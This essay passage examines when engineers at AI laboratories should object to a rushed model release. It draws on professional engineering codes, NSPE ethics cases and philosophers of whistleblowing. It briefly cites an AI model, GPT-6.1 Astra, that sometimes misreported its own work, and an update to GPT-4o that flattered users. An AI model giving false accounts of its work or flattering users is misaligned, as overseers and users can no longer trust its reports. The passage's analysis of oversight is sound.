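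The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objects to iterative deployment in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. It argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without doing so. If it did cause extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson's essay quotes a similar warning about an irreversible loss of control from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board the month before.

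Waiting can also do irreversible harm, such as the road deaths in RAND's late scenario. But a company can end a delay whenever the losses from waiting become too great, whereas it cannot recall a model once outsiders have copied its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. This favours waiting when the possible losses from waiting and from releasing are otherwise similar, but it does not justify waiting indefinitely.

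The test also fails when nobody knows the probabilities. If informed estimates of the chance of a defect run from 0.1% to 10%, the four weeks of testing save between $2.5 million and $250 million, and a manager can justify either decision by choosing an estimate. The decision then depends on who has to prove their case. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued in Fortune (2025) that the company's 2025 statement inclines OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Evidence that strong seldom exists before a launch, particularly if the company has cut short the tests that might have produced it. The opposite rule, that a developer must prove a model safe, would stop nearly every release, since no set of tests can rule out every fault. A more workable rule is to run, before deciding, any affordable test that would narrow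 the range of estimates.

Finally, the test adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A customer who tries an experimental product accepts some risk in return for its benefits, but Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to any risk when Uber's car hit her. If a launch brings $60 million to a company and its customers and puts $50 million of expected harm on strangers, the total is positive, but the strangers have good reason to object. People tolerate some risks imposed by others, such as ordinary traffic, but under speed limits, vehicle standards and compulsory insurance that they can influence as voters. Where no such rules exist, the company has made the decision for the strangers.

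### What an engineer has to show

An engineer can call a release premature without showing that it will probably do harm. In the worked example, the model has only a 2% chance of a serious defect, and waiting is still the right decision.

The engineer needs to identify a particular risk that the company knows about, or could see in its own results, and a test or safeguard that would reduce it. A general feeling that the model is not ready identifies neither, and such a feeling did not stop the release of the GPT-4o update, which some testers had found slightly off. Robbie Miller's email at Uber identified both, because he named the accidents and asked for a second person in each car.

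Next, the delay has to be worth its cost to everyone it affects. This is harder to show because engineers rarely know what a week's delay costs, but they can work out how likely a defect must be to justify the delay. If $5 billion is at stake, testing has a 50% chance of finding the defect, and the delay costs $40 million, testing is worthwhile when the chance of a defect is above 1.6%. Managers can supply the cost and evaluators the evidence about the defect, and they can then debate whether the chance is above or below 1.6%. The engineer should also explain why a cheaper measure, such as a smaller release or switching off one feature, would not be enough.

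The engineer should have less to prove when the harm would be irreversible, when nobody can estimate its probability, or when it would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. In those cases, the engineer should only have to show that the danger is credible and that a test or safeguard for it is unfinished. The people who want to launch should have to explain why the release cannot wait until that work is finished.

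## What do professional codes ask of an engineer, and do they work?

An engineer who has found a credible danger and an unfinished test still has to decide whom to tell and whether to keep working on the release. Professional codes, the published ethical rules of bodies of engineers or computing professionals, offer guidance on both. Four of them bear most directly on AI systems:

- The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, adopted its code in June 2018.
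- IEEE, a worldwide organisation of engineers and technical professionals, has a short code. The copy that Idaho State University publishes includes revisions up to June 2020.
- IEEE's Computer Society and ACM jointly wrote a longer code for software engineers. The Computer Society's website still carries the 1999 text.
- The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States. In its history of the code, NSPE (2026) lists no change after 2019.

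All four texts are older than ChatGPT, but British engineering bodies have revised their rules more recently. The Institution of Civil Engineers changed its code in April 2026, citing the rise of AI among its reasons (ICE, 2026). The Engineering Council also updated its principles that year, according to IGEM's *Engineering council publishes updated Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026). Those principles underpin the codes of Britain's licensed engineering institutions.

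### Approving a system for release

The joint code for software engineers comes closest to a rule against premature release. Under clause 1.03 of the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, engineers may approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe" and passes appropriate tests. Whoever approved OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update could say that it had passed its tests, but those tests were not appropriate because none of them measured flattery.

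Software engineers must also ensure adequate testing and endorse only documents they agree with, so an evaluator who thinks a test report is too favourable should not sign it. Another clause, on schedules, requires engineers to make significant trade-offs clear to their employer and available for users and the public to consider. On a strict reading, a laboratory's engineers should make sure the system card mentions any test the company shortened to meet a launch date.

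ACM's code is the only one of the four with a rule specifically for machine learning. Clause 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" in identifying and reducing the risks of such systems (ACM, 2018). If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Most frontier models fit that description. The clause therefore allows iterative deployment as long as the company keeps looking for faults after launch, but a company that moved all its evaluators straight to the next model would breach it.

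ACM's more general clause on avoiding harm, 1.2, applies less well to premature release. If harm is intended, those responsible must make sure it is ethically justified, though they need nobody else's agreement. If harm is unintended, they must undo or reduce it as far as possible. A company that releases a model with a known 2% chance of a serious defect doesn't intend any harm, so its clearest duty under this clause begins only after the harm occurs. Professionals should also consider the likely effects of a decision beforehand, but the clause gives no guidance on how large a risk is acceptable.

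Under the NSPE code, members may approve only engineering documents that conform to applicable standards. This works well for a bridge, but there may be no applicable standard for a new kind of AI model, and the engineer must then rely on the general duty to put public safety first. The IEEE code has no clause on approving products, though members agree to be honest and realistic in claims and estimates based on data.

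### Whom to tell, and when to refuse

The codes differ most in what an engineer should do after finding a danger:

| | ACM | IEEE | Software engineering code | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object inside the organisation | Obligation to report signs of risk | Agree to disclose dangers promptly, to an unnamed recipient | Shall report problems to the employer or client | Shall notify the employer if overruled when life or property is in danger |
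| Refuse | Own ethical judgement decides whether to take on work | No clause | Shall not approve software without good reason to think it safe | Shall not sign work that breaks engineering standards; shall withdraw if the employer insists |
| Notify an authority | May be necessary if leaders do not act | Not specified | Shall disclose dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities" | Shall notify an appropriate authority if overruled when life or property is in danger |
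| Go public | No explicit duty | Not specified | No explicit duty | May publish informed technical opinions |
| Usual wording | "Should", with some uses of "must" | "Agree to" | "Shall, as appropriate" | "Shall" |

ACM's code requires professionals to report any sign of a risk that might cause harm, and to report issues that might result in major risk "to appropriate parties". It leaves them to judge whether to tell an outsider. If leaders fail to reduce the risk, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but professionals should first assess the situation carefully, because misguided reports can also do harm.

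IEEE members agree to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. The clause names no recipient, so an engineer could read it as a duty to warn the public or think an email to a manager is enough. The software engineering code is more specific, but it qualifies nearly every duty with "as appropriate". An engineer who stays silent can therefore argue that disclosure was not appropriate, and an employer can make the same argument against an engineer who speaks up.

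NSPE's rule is the strictest. Under its code (reprinted in NSPE, 2021), engineers whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". But it is unclear whether ignoring an engineer counts as overruling one, as when Uber's executives reportedly did not reply to Robbie Miller's warning. The appropriate authority is also harder to identify for a chatbot than for a boiler.

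None of the codes plainly requires an engineer to go to the press. An engineer who has told the right authority will usually have done everything the codes require, even if the authority does nothing.

### Confidentiality and loyalty

Evidence that a model is not ready usually consists of confidential test results. All the codes except IEEE's have a clause protecting an employer's confidential information, but each of these clauses allows some disclosure for safety reasons.

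Under ACM's code, professionals should keep information confidential unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's regulations or the code itself. They may then disclose it only to appropriate authorities, which would not include a newspaper. The exception for an organisation's regulations could matter a great deal at AI laboratories. If a laboratory skipped a test that its own safety framework required, an engineer could reasonably argue that the records were evidence of a breach and that the code allowed their disclosure to a regulator.

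ACM's members must also follow their employer's policies unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility if they break it.

The software engineering code requires engineers to keep information private when this is consistent with the law and the public interest. It also bars them from acting against their employer's interests unless "a higher ethical concern is being compromised". In that case, they should inform the employer or another appropriate authority. NSPE's code requires members to act as "faithful agents or trustees" and not to reveal information without consent unless the law or the code authorises or requires it.

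NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, a panel of seven licensed engineers, interprets the code through mostly hypothetical cases. It has considered how strong the evidence of danger must be before safety overrides confidentiality. In Case 89-7, an engineer inspected the structure of an occupied apartment building under a confidentiality agreement. The client told him that the electrical and mechanical systems violated safety codes, but planned to sell the building without repairing them. The engineer knew that the faults could injure the occupants but did not report them to the authorities, which the board judged unethical.

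In Case 97-13, an engineer inspecting a bridge's pavement noticed what looked like an old defect in the wall, near where a police car had broken through and fallen into the river. He told his client, who told the public agency that owned the bridge. At the client's request, he left the defect out of his final report but kept it in his notes. The board approved of the omission because he was only guessing at the cause and nothing indicated that he was an expert in structures. It also expected him to check that the agency followed up, and to consider other steps only if the agency did nothing.

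OpenAI's expert testers were closer to the bridge inspector's position when some of them felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. By the board's reasoning, they should have reported the feeling, written it down and checked whether anyone had looked into it, but going straight to a regulator would have been an overreaction. Someone with test results showing a serious danger would be closer to the position of the engineer in the apartment building.

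### What managers owe to engineers who object

Clause 5.12 of the software engineering code prohibits managers from punishing anyone "for expressing ethical concerns about a project". The code also prohibits them from asking an engineer to do anything inconsistent with it. IEEE's members agree not to retaliate against people who report a violation of its code. This protection is narrower, because an engineer can object to a release without accusing anyone of a violation. ACM's leaders should support policies that reflect its principles, and ACM considers it inconsistent with its code to retaliate against people who report suspected violations in good faith.

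NSPE's code has no separate clause on retaliation, but its board has condemned the practice. In another hypothetical case published by NSPE, a quality engineer at a boiler manufacturer found that cheaper valves and switches could be unsafe and rejected the first shipment. His supervisor, also a licensed engineer, overruled him, then fired him for insubordination when he took the matter to senior management. The engineer then contacted a federal agency. The board decided that he had properly tried to resolve the problem inside the company, that he was right to contact the agency, and that the supervisor had acted unethically.

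The facts resemble Robert Gruendel's allegations about Figure AI, which the company denies. The board can stipulate that the valves tested badly and that the firing followed the complaint, but a real engineer has to prove such facts. Whether a court would give any weight to a professional code depends on employment law.

A code written for engineers may also fail to cover the person who applies the pressure. In NSPE's *Modifying Questionable Prints*, the board noted that a manager who is not an engineer may not be culpable under the code.

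### Safe under today's standards: Case 96-4

The case closest to a rushed AI release is NSPE's *Software Design Testing* (Case 96-4). An engineer works on software for nuclear plants and for systems that control air and water quality. Extensive tests show that the software is safe under existing standards, but a standards body is about to publish new draft standards that it may not meet.

The engineer has proposed further tests, which would be expensive, delay the software by at least six months and put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The public would also pay significantly higher utility rates in the meantime. Customers want the software now, and jobs may depend on it. The managers want to satisfy the customers but also to be sure that the software is safe, so they ask the engineer for a recommendation.

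The board decided that the engineer had a professional obligation to recommend more testing and explain why it was needed. It accepted that the financial pressures were important but wanted the company to weigh them separately from the technical question of whether to recommend the tests. It suggested that the engineer write a technical report on the existing results and the new testing procedure, so that the company could make an informed decision.

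This gives the engineer a narrower job than deciding whether a delay is worthwhile. In the earlier example of a laboratory deciding whether to test for four more weeks, the evaluator would estimate how likely the tests were to find a defect and how much harm the defect could do. Managers would weigh that estimate against the downsides of delay. The evaluator should not change the estimate or leave out the recommendation just because a rival is about to launch.

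The separation protects the quality of the advice, since an engineer who factors the launch date into their advice hides the size of the risk from the people who must decide. But it can't settle how much testing is enough, which the board called one of the hardest questions engineers face and left to their reasonable professional judgement in each case. If evaluators recommended every test with some technical value, managers would soon ignore their recommendations.

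The board also didn't have to decide what the engineer should do if the company refused. NSPE's duty to notify an authority applies when overruling the engineer endangers life or property. In this case, the software has passed the existing standards, and nobody knows whether it would fail the new ones. The company could reasonably say that the engineer had pointed out an uncertainty rather than a danger. Frontier AI developers could often say the same, because an unfinished test leaves the danger unknown. The engineer would have a strong duty to recommend the test but a much weaker case for reporting the company.

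The company's managers had asked for advice and wanted a safe product, which made objecting unusually easy. NSPE's code doesn't mention software testing, so the duty to recommend it comes from the board's interpretation of broader duties. Software engineers can instead rely on another code, which has an explicit clause about adequate testing.

### Driverless vehicles: Case 16-5

Twenty years later, the board returned to that reasoning in NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, Case 16-5. A carmaker considering a driverless system has put a consulting engineer on its risk assessment team. The team discusses an unavoidable crash. The car could protect its passengers, or it could avoid killing a pedestrian or cyclist by hitting something like a telephone pole, which would probably injure some passengers seriously but not fatally.

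The board thought the car should minimise harm, affecting as few people as possible. Most of its reasoning concerned the engineer, who had to participate fully in the team, express every safety concern "clearly and unambiguously" and look for technical ways to reduce the risks. If necessary, the engineer should also propose that the company do further study before anyone used the system.

In discussing the earlier software case, the board said the engineer's recommendation rested only on technical findings, not on business considerations. It also interpreted the case as supporting a principle that engineers should strive to do no harm. Taken literally, that principle would rule out almost every release, including that of a self-driving car that was safer than a human driver but sometimes crashed. But the board required the engineer only to propose more study where it was needed.

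Before the Tempe crash, an Uber engineer following this advice would have said plainly that the software did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and proposed a fix, such as better software or a second operator, before more tests on public roads. But the board did not say what engineers should do if the company rejects their proposal, which is when a code would matter most to someone under commercial pressure.

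### When reporting is a right and not a duty: Case 82-5

An engineer has more freedom to stay silent when a fault wastes money but endangers nobody. In NSPE's *Whistleblowing* (1982), Case 82-5, an engineer at a defence contractor told his managers that a subcontractor's deficient work would cause excessive costs and delays. They rejected his comments and, after further argument, put a critical memo in his file, placed him on three months' probation and warned that they would dismiss him if his performance did not improve.

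The board decided that the engineer had no ethical obligation to continue his campaign or report the matter, but had "an ethical right to do so as a matter of personal conscience". According to NSPE, the code requires engineers to withdraw and report to the authorities only when public health, safety or welfare is in danger. The board considered wasted public money relevant to ethics, but did not require engineers to blow the whistle on it. It warned that engineers who do so may lose their jobs, even if a court or politicians later side with them.

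In Case 65-12, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review found that engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to work on it. In Case 61-10, engineers objected to the redesign of a commercial product that raised no safety question, and the board called the redesign a business decision that they could not challenge on ethical grounds. Both decisions predate 1980, and NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before then may no longer be valid.

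Whether a fault in an AI model is dangerous or merely poor quality depends on how the model is used. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, sometimes misreported its own work. If a model with that fault drafts marketing copy, the result may be a few wasted hours, and an engineer has at most a right to complain outside the company. If it manages hospital records, a false report that it has completed a task could injure a patient, and the engineer's duty becomes much stronger. A laboratory releases the same model for both uses, so its engineers need to know who will use it, and for what, before they can tell how serious a fault is.

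### Who has to follow the codes?

The software engineering code is meant to apply to anyone who claims to be a software engineer or hopes to become one, but its writers cannot make anyone obey it. ACM can discipline its members, who joined voluntarily. A laboratory can employ people who belong to none of these bodies, and ACM's complaints procedure has no way to discipline the laboratory itself.

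ACM's complaint procedure, as it stood in August 2022, could do little about an imminent launch. An engineer who hears about a rushed test may have only days to act, and a contested complaint could take ten months. A complaint normally has to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee can decline to pursue it, and ACM may refuse cases that are already before a court or in which another organisation has a greater interest. Otherwise, ACM aims to finish a preliminary inquiry within six months. A disputed case then usually goes to a hearing before ACM's governing council at least 30 days later, and any penalty needs the votes of three-quarters of all council members. The member has 30 days to appeal, and the president tries to decide the appeal within 60.

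ACM's penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. ACM can also bar members from its conferences and publications, which could damage the career of a researcher who publishes there, though a product manager who never attends an ACM conference would lose little. Expulsion does not take away a member's job or right to build software. ACM also expects everyone involved, including the complainant, to keep the proceedings confidential, except when consulting a lawyer or talking to immediate family.

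Engineers in the US need a state licence to offer services to the public, and a state board can suspend or revoke it. State registration laws also include ethical rules, in varying detail. A licensed engineer can tell an employer that signing an unsafe design could end their career, and the employer can't easily find a replacement who doesn't face the same risk.

Licensing rarely helps engineers at AI laboratories. Most states exempt employees of industrial companies from needing a licence to work on their employer's own products. The rationale is that the company answers for what its staff produce. Because of the exemption, a manager whose engineer refuses to approve a model can usually ask another engineer, and neither engineer has a licence at stake.

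NSPE wants to change this for some AI work. It says people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the standards for a professional engineering license. It argues that licensing would ensure they have the necessary qualifications, experience and accountability.

Licensing would work best where engineers agree on what competent work looks like. An examiner can test whether someone knows how to calculate the load on a beam, but evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model deceives people. NSPE also represents licensed engineers, so it has an interest in more jobs requiring a licence. The phrase "direct impact on public safety" clearly covers software that controls a water plant, but it is less clear whether it covers a general chatbot that thousands of businesses adapt for their own uses.

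A licensing rule would also have to identify who is responsible for a system that hundreds of people build. American engineering calls this responsibility "responsible charge." According to NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the responsible engineer must make or directly supervise the engineering decisions from conception to completion, and reviewing the finished drawings is not enough. The case concerned an engineer who glanced over plans drafted by an AI tool and signed them although they lacked required safety features, which the board judged unethical. By that standard, an executive who read a summary of test results the day before launch could not be in responsible charge of a model.

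### Can a profession forbid its members to compete?

NSPE once tried to use its code to reduce commercial pressure directly. The code prohibited engineers from competing for work on price, because NSPE believed that price competition would lead them to cut corners on safety. The US government challenged the ban under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected NSPE's defence, holding that a professional association may not restrict competition on the theory that competition itself harms the public. NSPE then removed the ban from its code.

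NSPE (2026) describes the ruling as requiring that concerns about quality be addressed through lawful standards and regulation instead of private restraints on the market. The argument that failed in court resembles the one in the race models. A professional body would therefore take a legal risk by telling members at rival laboratories not to compete on release dates. A clause requiring members to finish particular safety tests would be easier to defend, because each company could still launch as soon as it had met the standard. But it would reduce the pressure on engineers only if their competitors' engineers had to follow it too.

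### Does a code change what engineers decide?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant responded to 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions at work. Some were told to consider ACM's code, and there was no observed difference between their answers and those of a control group.

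The result is evidence against the idea that employers can improve decisions by handing out a code. The participants were reminded of the code just before they answered, whereas an engineer under pressure may not have looked at one for years. If that reminder made no difference, a poster in the office is unlikely to do better.

With 168 participants, though, the study could have missed a modest effect. Suppose the two groups were equal and half the people in each would normally choose the more ethical answer. On a single scenario, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 15 percentage points, so a code that changed the decision of one developer in ten could go unnoticed. Combining the 11 scenarios gives a more precise estimate, but less than 11 times as much information, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

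Participants also made their choices alone and on paper, with no manager waiting for an answer and no salary to lose. Many people know what they ought to do in such a scenario but would find it harder to do at work. Even if a code doesn't change what an engineer believes, it might still help that engineer to act, for example by providing a rule to quote in a meeting. The software engineering code was written partly for this purpose, as a statement of the profession's position that individuals and teams could appeal to.

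How much a professional code helps an engineer who objects to a release depends on the employer. Citing clause 1.03 to a manager who has never heard of it does little to strengthen the objection. If the company has written the clause into its release procedure, the manager has to explain why the release should go ahead without the tests. Researchers could test this difference by giving teams a launch deadline and an unfinished safety test, and making the code binding for half of them. They should count how many teams delay the launch and how many members object before the decision, because a rule could lead more people to object without changing the outcome.

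## How far does the moral duty to resist go?

Professional codes require engineers to report dangers, but they contain little argument for why anyone should risk a job to do so. Few people at AI laboratories are bound by these codes. Philosophers have tried to explain when someone without a professional licence would still have a duty to resist, and how much that duty could require them to sacrifice. Their answers are easier to compare when applied to a single case.

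### An evaluator with six days

Suppose a laboratory has planned six weeks of tests to find out whether a new model can help an untrained person break into the computers that control a water plant. A rival then announces a launch, and managers cut the testing to six days. The evaluator completes 40 of the 280 planned trials. In two, the model finds a way into the simulated plant. Either the model has a dangerous ability or a flaw in the simulation makes breaking in too easy, and she would need three more weeks to find out which. Her manager tells her to sign a statement that the planned tests are complete and found no evidence of danger.

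She thinks there is a 10% chance that the ability is real and, if it is, a 10% chance that someone will use it in an attack that kills 1,000 people. Releasing the model now therefore carries a 1% chance of such an attack, or 10 deaths on average. Both estimates are rough, and by far the most likely outcome is that there is no attack.

The engineer can see that the statement is false without knowing whether the model is dangerous, because the tests are not complete and two trials did produce some evidence. She could honestly sign a different statement that gave the number of trials, the two unexplained results and the time she needs to explain them. It is harder to say what she must do if her manager rejects that version and the launch goes ahead.

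### De George's five conditions

The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known answer in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. De George thought that employees of a large company may go public about a product's safety if:

- the product will do serious and considerable harm;
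- they have told their superiors about their concerns;
- their immediate superiors have not satisfied them, and they have used every channel inside the company, including the board of directors.

An employee who meets these conditions may speak out or stay silent. De George added two more before silence becomes wrong:

- the employee has documented evidence "that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that the employee is right and the company's policy is wrong;
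- there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

The extra conditions make sense if disclosure itself harms people. Colleagues can lose their jobs, and the employee who discloses usually suffers too, so De George required disclosure only of people who were probably right and would probably succeed.

The evaluator's case does not fit De George's conditions well, because he wrote about harm that a product *will* do, and she expects no harm in 99 cases out of 100. Read literally, the conditions would not even permit her to go public. That reading would rule out nearly every warning about catastrophic risks from AI, since hardly any developer releases a system that it expects to cause a disaster. Engineers also do not judge other dangers this way. An engineer who found a 1% chance that a bridge would collapse and kill 1,000 people would call the bridge dangerous.

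Requiring an engineer to use every internal channel is reasonable when a car will stay on sale for years, but an AI laboratory may release a system in two days, before its board next meets. A sensible version of the condition would have the evaluator try every channel that could still work in time, writing to several levels of the laboratory at once if necessary.

Whether she has enough evidence for a duty depends on what she has to prove. Two odd results in 40 trials would not convince an impartial observer that the model is dangerous. But the test plan, her log and the statement her manager wrote could easily convince the same observer that the company should finish the tests before release. She only has to prove the second claim if, as argued earlier, an engineer can show that a release is premature without showing that it will probably do harm.

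The condition about preventing harm is the hardest to meet. Suppose a public warning has an even chance of delaying the launch long enough for the evaluator to find and repair the fault. The warning would prevent an attack in only one case in 200, because in most of the others no attack would have happened anyway. If De George meant that disclosure must probably avert an actual disaster, nobody could have a duty to disclose a grave but improbable danger. If he meant that disclosure must probably remove the risk, the evaluator comes close to having a duty to disclose, because her warning has an even chance of doing that.

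### Davis and complicity

Michael Davis, another philosopher, thought this approach, which he called the standard theory, had the wrong foundation. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* describes the theory as resting on an obligation to prevent serious harm to others. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argued that the theory doesn't fit what people know about actual whistleblowers. They often suffer heavily for speaking, although an ordinary duty to rescue strangers applies only when the rescue requires little sacrifice. Some reveal wrongs that threaten no serious harm. Many fail to prevent any harm, so a duty that depends on success would rarely have applied to them.

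Davis tested his theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. TU Delft's *The Challenger launch decision* recounts that the company advised against the January 1986 launch, then withdrew its advice after further discussion. The shuttle broke apart and all seven people on board died. Boisjoly later testified before the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. His testimony could not save the crew, so a duty to prevent their deaths cannot explain why he ought to have testified.

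Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis misread both the theory and the cases. Boisjoly's testimony, for example, could still help prevent the next accident. TU Delft points out that no space flight is absolutely safe, so the bad outcome does not by itself prove that the decision to launch was wrong, and the same applies to an AI release.

Davis bases the duty on the employee's own part in the wrong. Roughly, people must disclose what they have learned at work if they belong to the organisation voluntarily, it is engaged in a serious moral wrong, and their work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak. The duty applies only if they have good reason to believe this and are right. They need not show that speaking will prevent harm.

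Signing the statement would make the evaluator a direct contributor, but refusing to sign may not end her part in it. If the laboratory cites her 40 trials in its system card as proof that the model is safe, her work supports a false claim whether or not her name is on it. She could end her complicity by getting the claim corrected internally. If the laboratory refused, Davis's account would support disclosure.

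A small chance of disaster raises a different difficulty for Davis's complicity account, which requires the engineer to be right that a wrong is under way. If the wrong is the deaths, she cannot know that she has a duty until someone attacks a water plant. If the wrong is misleading customers and regulators about a test that bears on people's safety, it is complete on launch day, even if no attack follows. Under this account, she therefore has a clear duty when the laboratory lies about the risk, but a much less certain one when it takes the same risk openly.

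Small changes to the case show where the two accounts part. The table assumes that the person has already tried every internal channel.

| Version of the case | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory publishes the false statement | May disclose, and must if the evidence and the likely effect are strong enough | Must disclose |
| The laboratory admits that it cut the tests short | May disclose, and must if the evidence and the likely effect are strong enough | Must disclose only if the release is itself a serious wrong |
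| A colleague who did no work on the model comes across the results | May disclose, and must if the evidence and the likely effect are strong enough | Probably has no duty |
| The model is public and nobody can recall it | Has no duty unless disclosure can still prevent harm | Must disclose if the evaluator's work still supports a false account |

The uninvolved colleague is the most awkward case for Davis. If one email to a regulator could remove a real risk of 1,000 deaths, it seems odd to excuse the colleague because she worked on a different product. The model that nobody can recall is awkward for De George, because his account would let a laboratory remove the duty to disclose by launching quickly. But we can accept both accounts. People can have one duty to prevent serious harm and another to stop contributing to wrongs, and the evaluator has reasons of both kinds. On either account,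 she should first refuse the false statement and tell the people who can stop the launch.

### "Someone else will sign it"

Her manager might add the replaceability argument, that if she refuses, a colleague will sign within the hour. Jonathan Glover's example was a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons and observes, correctly, that another scientist would have taken it. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, noted that a hired killer could offer the same excuse. Few people would accept it from the killer, but anyone who thinks the rightness of an act depends on its consequences will find it hard to refute.

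According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover thought that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. But he thought that people claim to make no difference far more often than they are entitled to.

People often confuse a small difference with none. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the colleague will sign and a 10% chance that the refusal will delay the launch until the tests are finished. If the release would cause 10 deaths on average, refusing saves one life on average. That matters, even though it looks trivial beside the size of the AI industry. Glover pointed out that people consider saving one life very important when they are not thinking about millions.

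Harm can also be hard to notice when many people share in causing it. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The following week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 lunches. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, although the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, and called this the principle of divisibility.

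The principle does not apply where a sharp threshold separates one result from another. For example, a vote for a candidate who already has a majority adds nothing to the victory. Whether an evaluator's signature adds to the harm or is like that extra vote depends on the laboratory's procedure. If a launch needs three signatures out of five and four people have signed, a fifth signature changes nothing directly. By contrast, if ten evaluators each skip a few tests, and each thereby raises the chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people by a tenth of a percentage point, each adds one death on average.

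Glover replied to the weapons scientist mainly by pointing to the side effects of refusing. Someone who turns down the job can do useful research instead, while the person who takes it may not have been choosing work for its usefulness to society. Refusing on principle can also make such work less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. The evaluator's colleague at the next desk will probably ask why she refused, and may then read the two odd results before signing.

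These effects can reinforce themselves, in what Glover called a spiral. A small party that gains votes looks more likely to win, which brings it more votes. After one evaluator has refused, a second finds it easier, and managers may start to allow for refusals when they set a schedule. A spiral can equally run the other way, with each false signature making the next look more like routine paperwork. Nobody can tell in advance where either spiral will begin, so the evaluator should give some weight to the chance of starting one, but she can't count on it.

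People often respond to the replaceability argument by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover found this unhelpful. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that the question is fair only if it describes the act in full. The evaluator would have to ask what would happen if everyone signed *whenever a colleague would otherwise have signed*, and again nothing would change.

Glover also doubted appeals to fairness. If one person stops pushing a stalled car, the others have to push harder, but staying at home on election day doesn't make it harder for neighbours to vote. Pomona College objects that letting others do all the work can be unfair even if it doesn't add to their work. In any case, the evaluator's position is closer to pushing the car, because managers can more easily ignore or punish four objectors than five.

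Glover admitted that side effects cannot defeat the replaceability argument every time. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work might do more good by taking the job. Many people would still say that the scientist should refuse, and some would quote Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that such people may keep their own hands clean at other people's expense. He discussed an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives but offer to free 19 of them if a visitor will shoot one. Williams thought the right answer was not obvious, because people's sense of what they can bring themselves to do is part of their integrity. Glover replied that people can examine such feelings and set some of them aside without losing their integrity.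 He added that one can admire the character of a visitor who refuses to shoot and still think the refusal was the wrong decision.

That objection has little force against an evaluator who refuses to sign. If her colleague signs the same statement an hour later, her refusal has left nobody worse off. The objection has more force if signing would keep her in a job where she could stop a worse release next year. But then she has to be honest about how likely that is. Glover also warned that people who plan to deceive in one part of their lives may find that the habit spreads to the rest. An evaluator who signs one false report, even for good strategic reasons, gives others and herself less reason to trust her next one.

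### Many hands

If somebody attacks a water plant with the model's help, investigators will find many people who contributed. A product manager shortened the schedule, the evaluator ran too few trials, her colleague signed, a committee read a summary, and an executive approved the launch. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result.

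Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, kept two ordinary tests of responsibility. People are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected two easy solutions. Blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all, and blaming individuals can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the outcome.

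The evaluator's signature seems to fail the first test because the launch would have happened without it. Thompson replied that if being replaceable excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, so nobody is responsible. He therefore counted an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no one else been ready to do the same thing, and the evaluator's signature meets that condition.

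Thompson and Glover were answering different questions. Thompson's argument shows that the evaluator can deserve blame for signing even though her colleague would have signed instead. It does not settle whether refusing would have protected anyone, which was Glover's question. The evaluator can accept both answers and conclude that signing would be wrong even if refusing saves nobody.

Thompson also recommended describing outcomes more precisely. Hundreds of people may have contributed to the attack on the plant, but only one signed a statement she knew was false, and only a few decided to cut six weeks to six days.

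Under the second test, managers are responsible more often than they might expect. An executive who says that nobody mentioned the two odd results has an excuse only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. According to Thompson, the executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable, and strong incentives to finish a job quickly make them probable. Saying "I had no choice" doesn't usually excuse anyone completely either. Thompson borrowed Aristotle's example of a captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain did not choose the storm but is still responsible for choosing between the options it left. An evaluator who must either sign or risk dismissal is in a similar position, but the pressure on her is a reason to blame her less than the people who limited her options.

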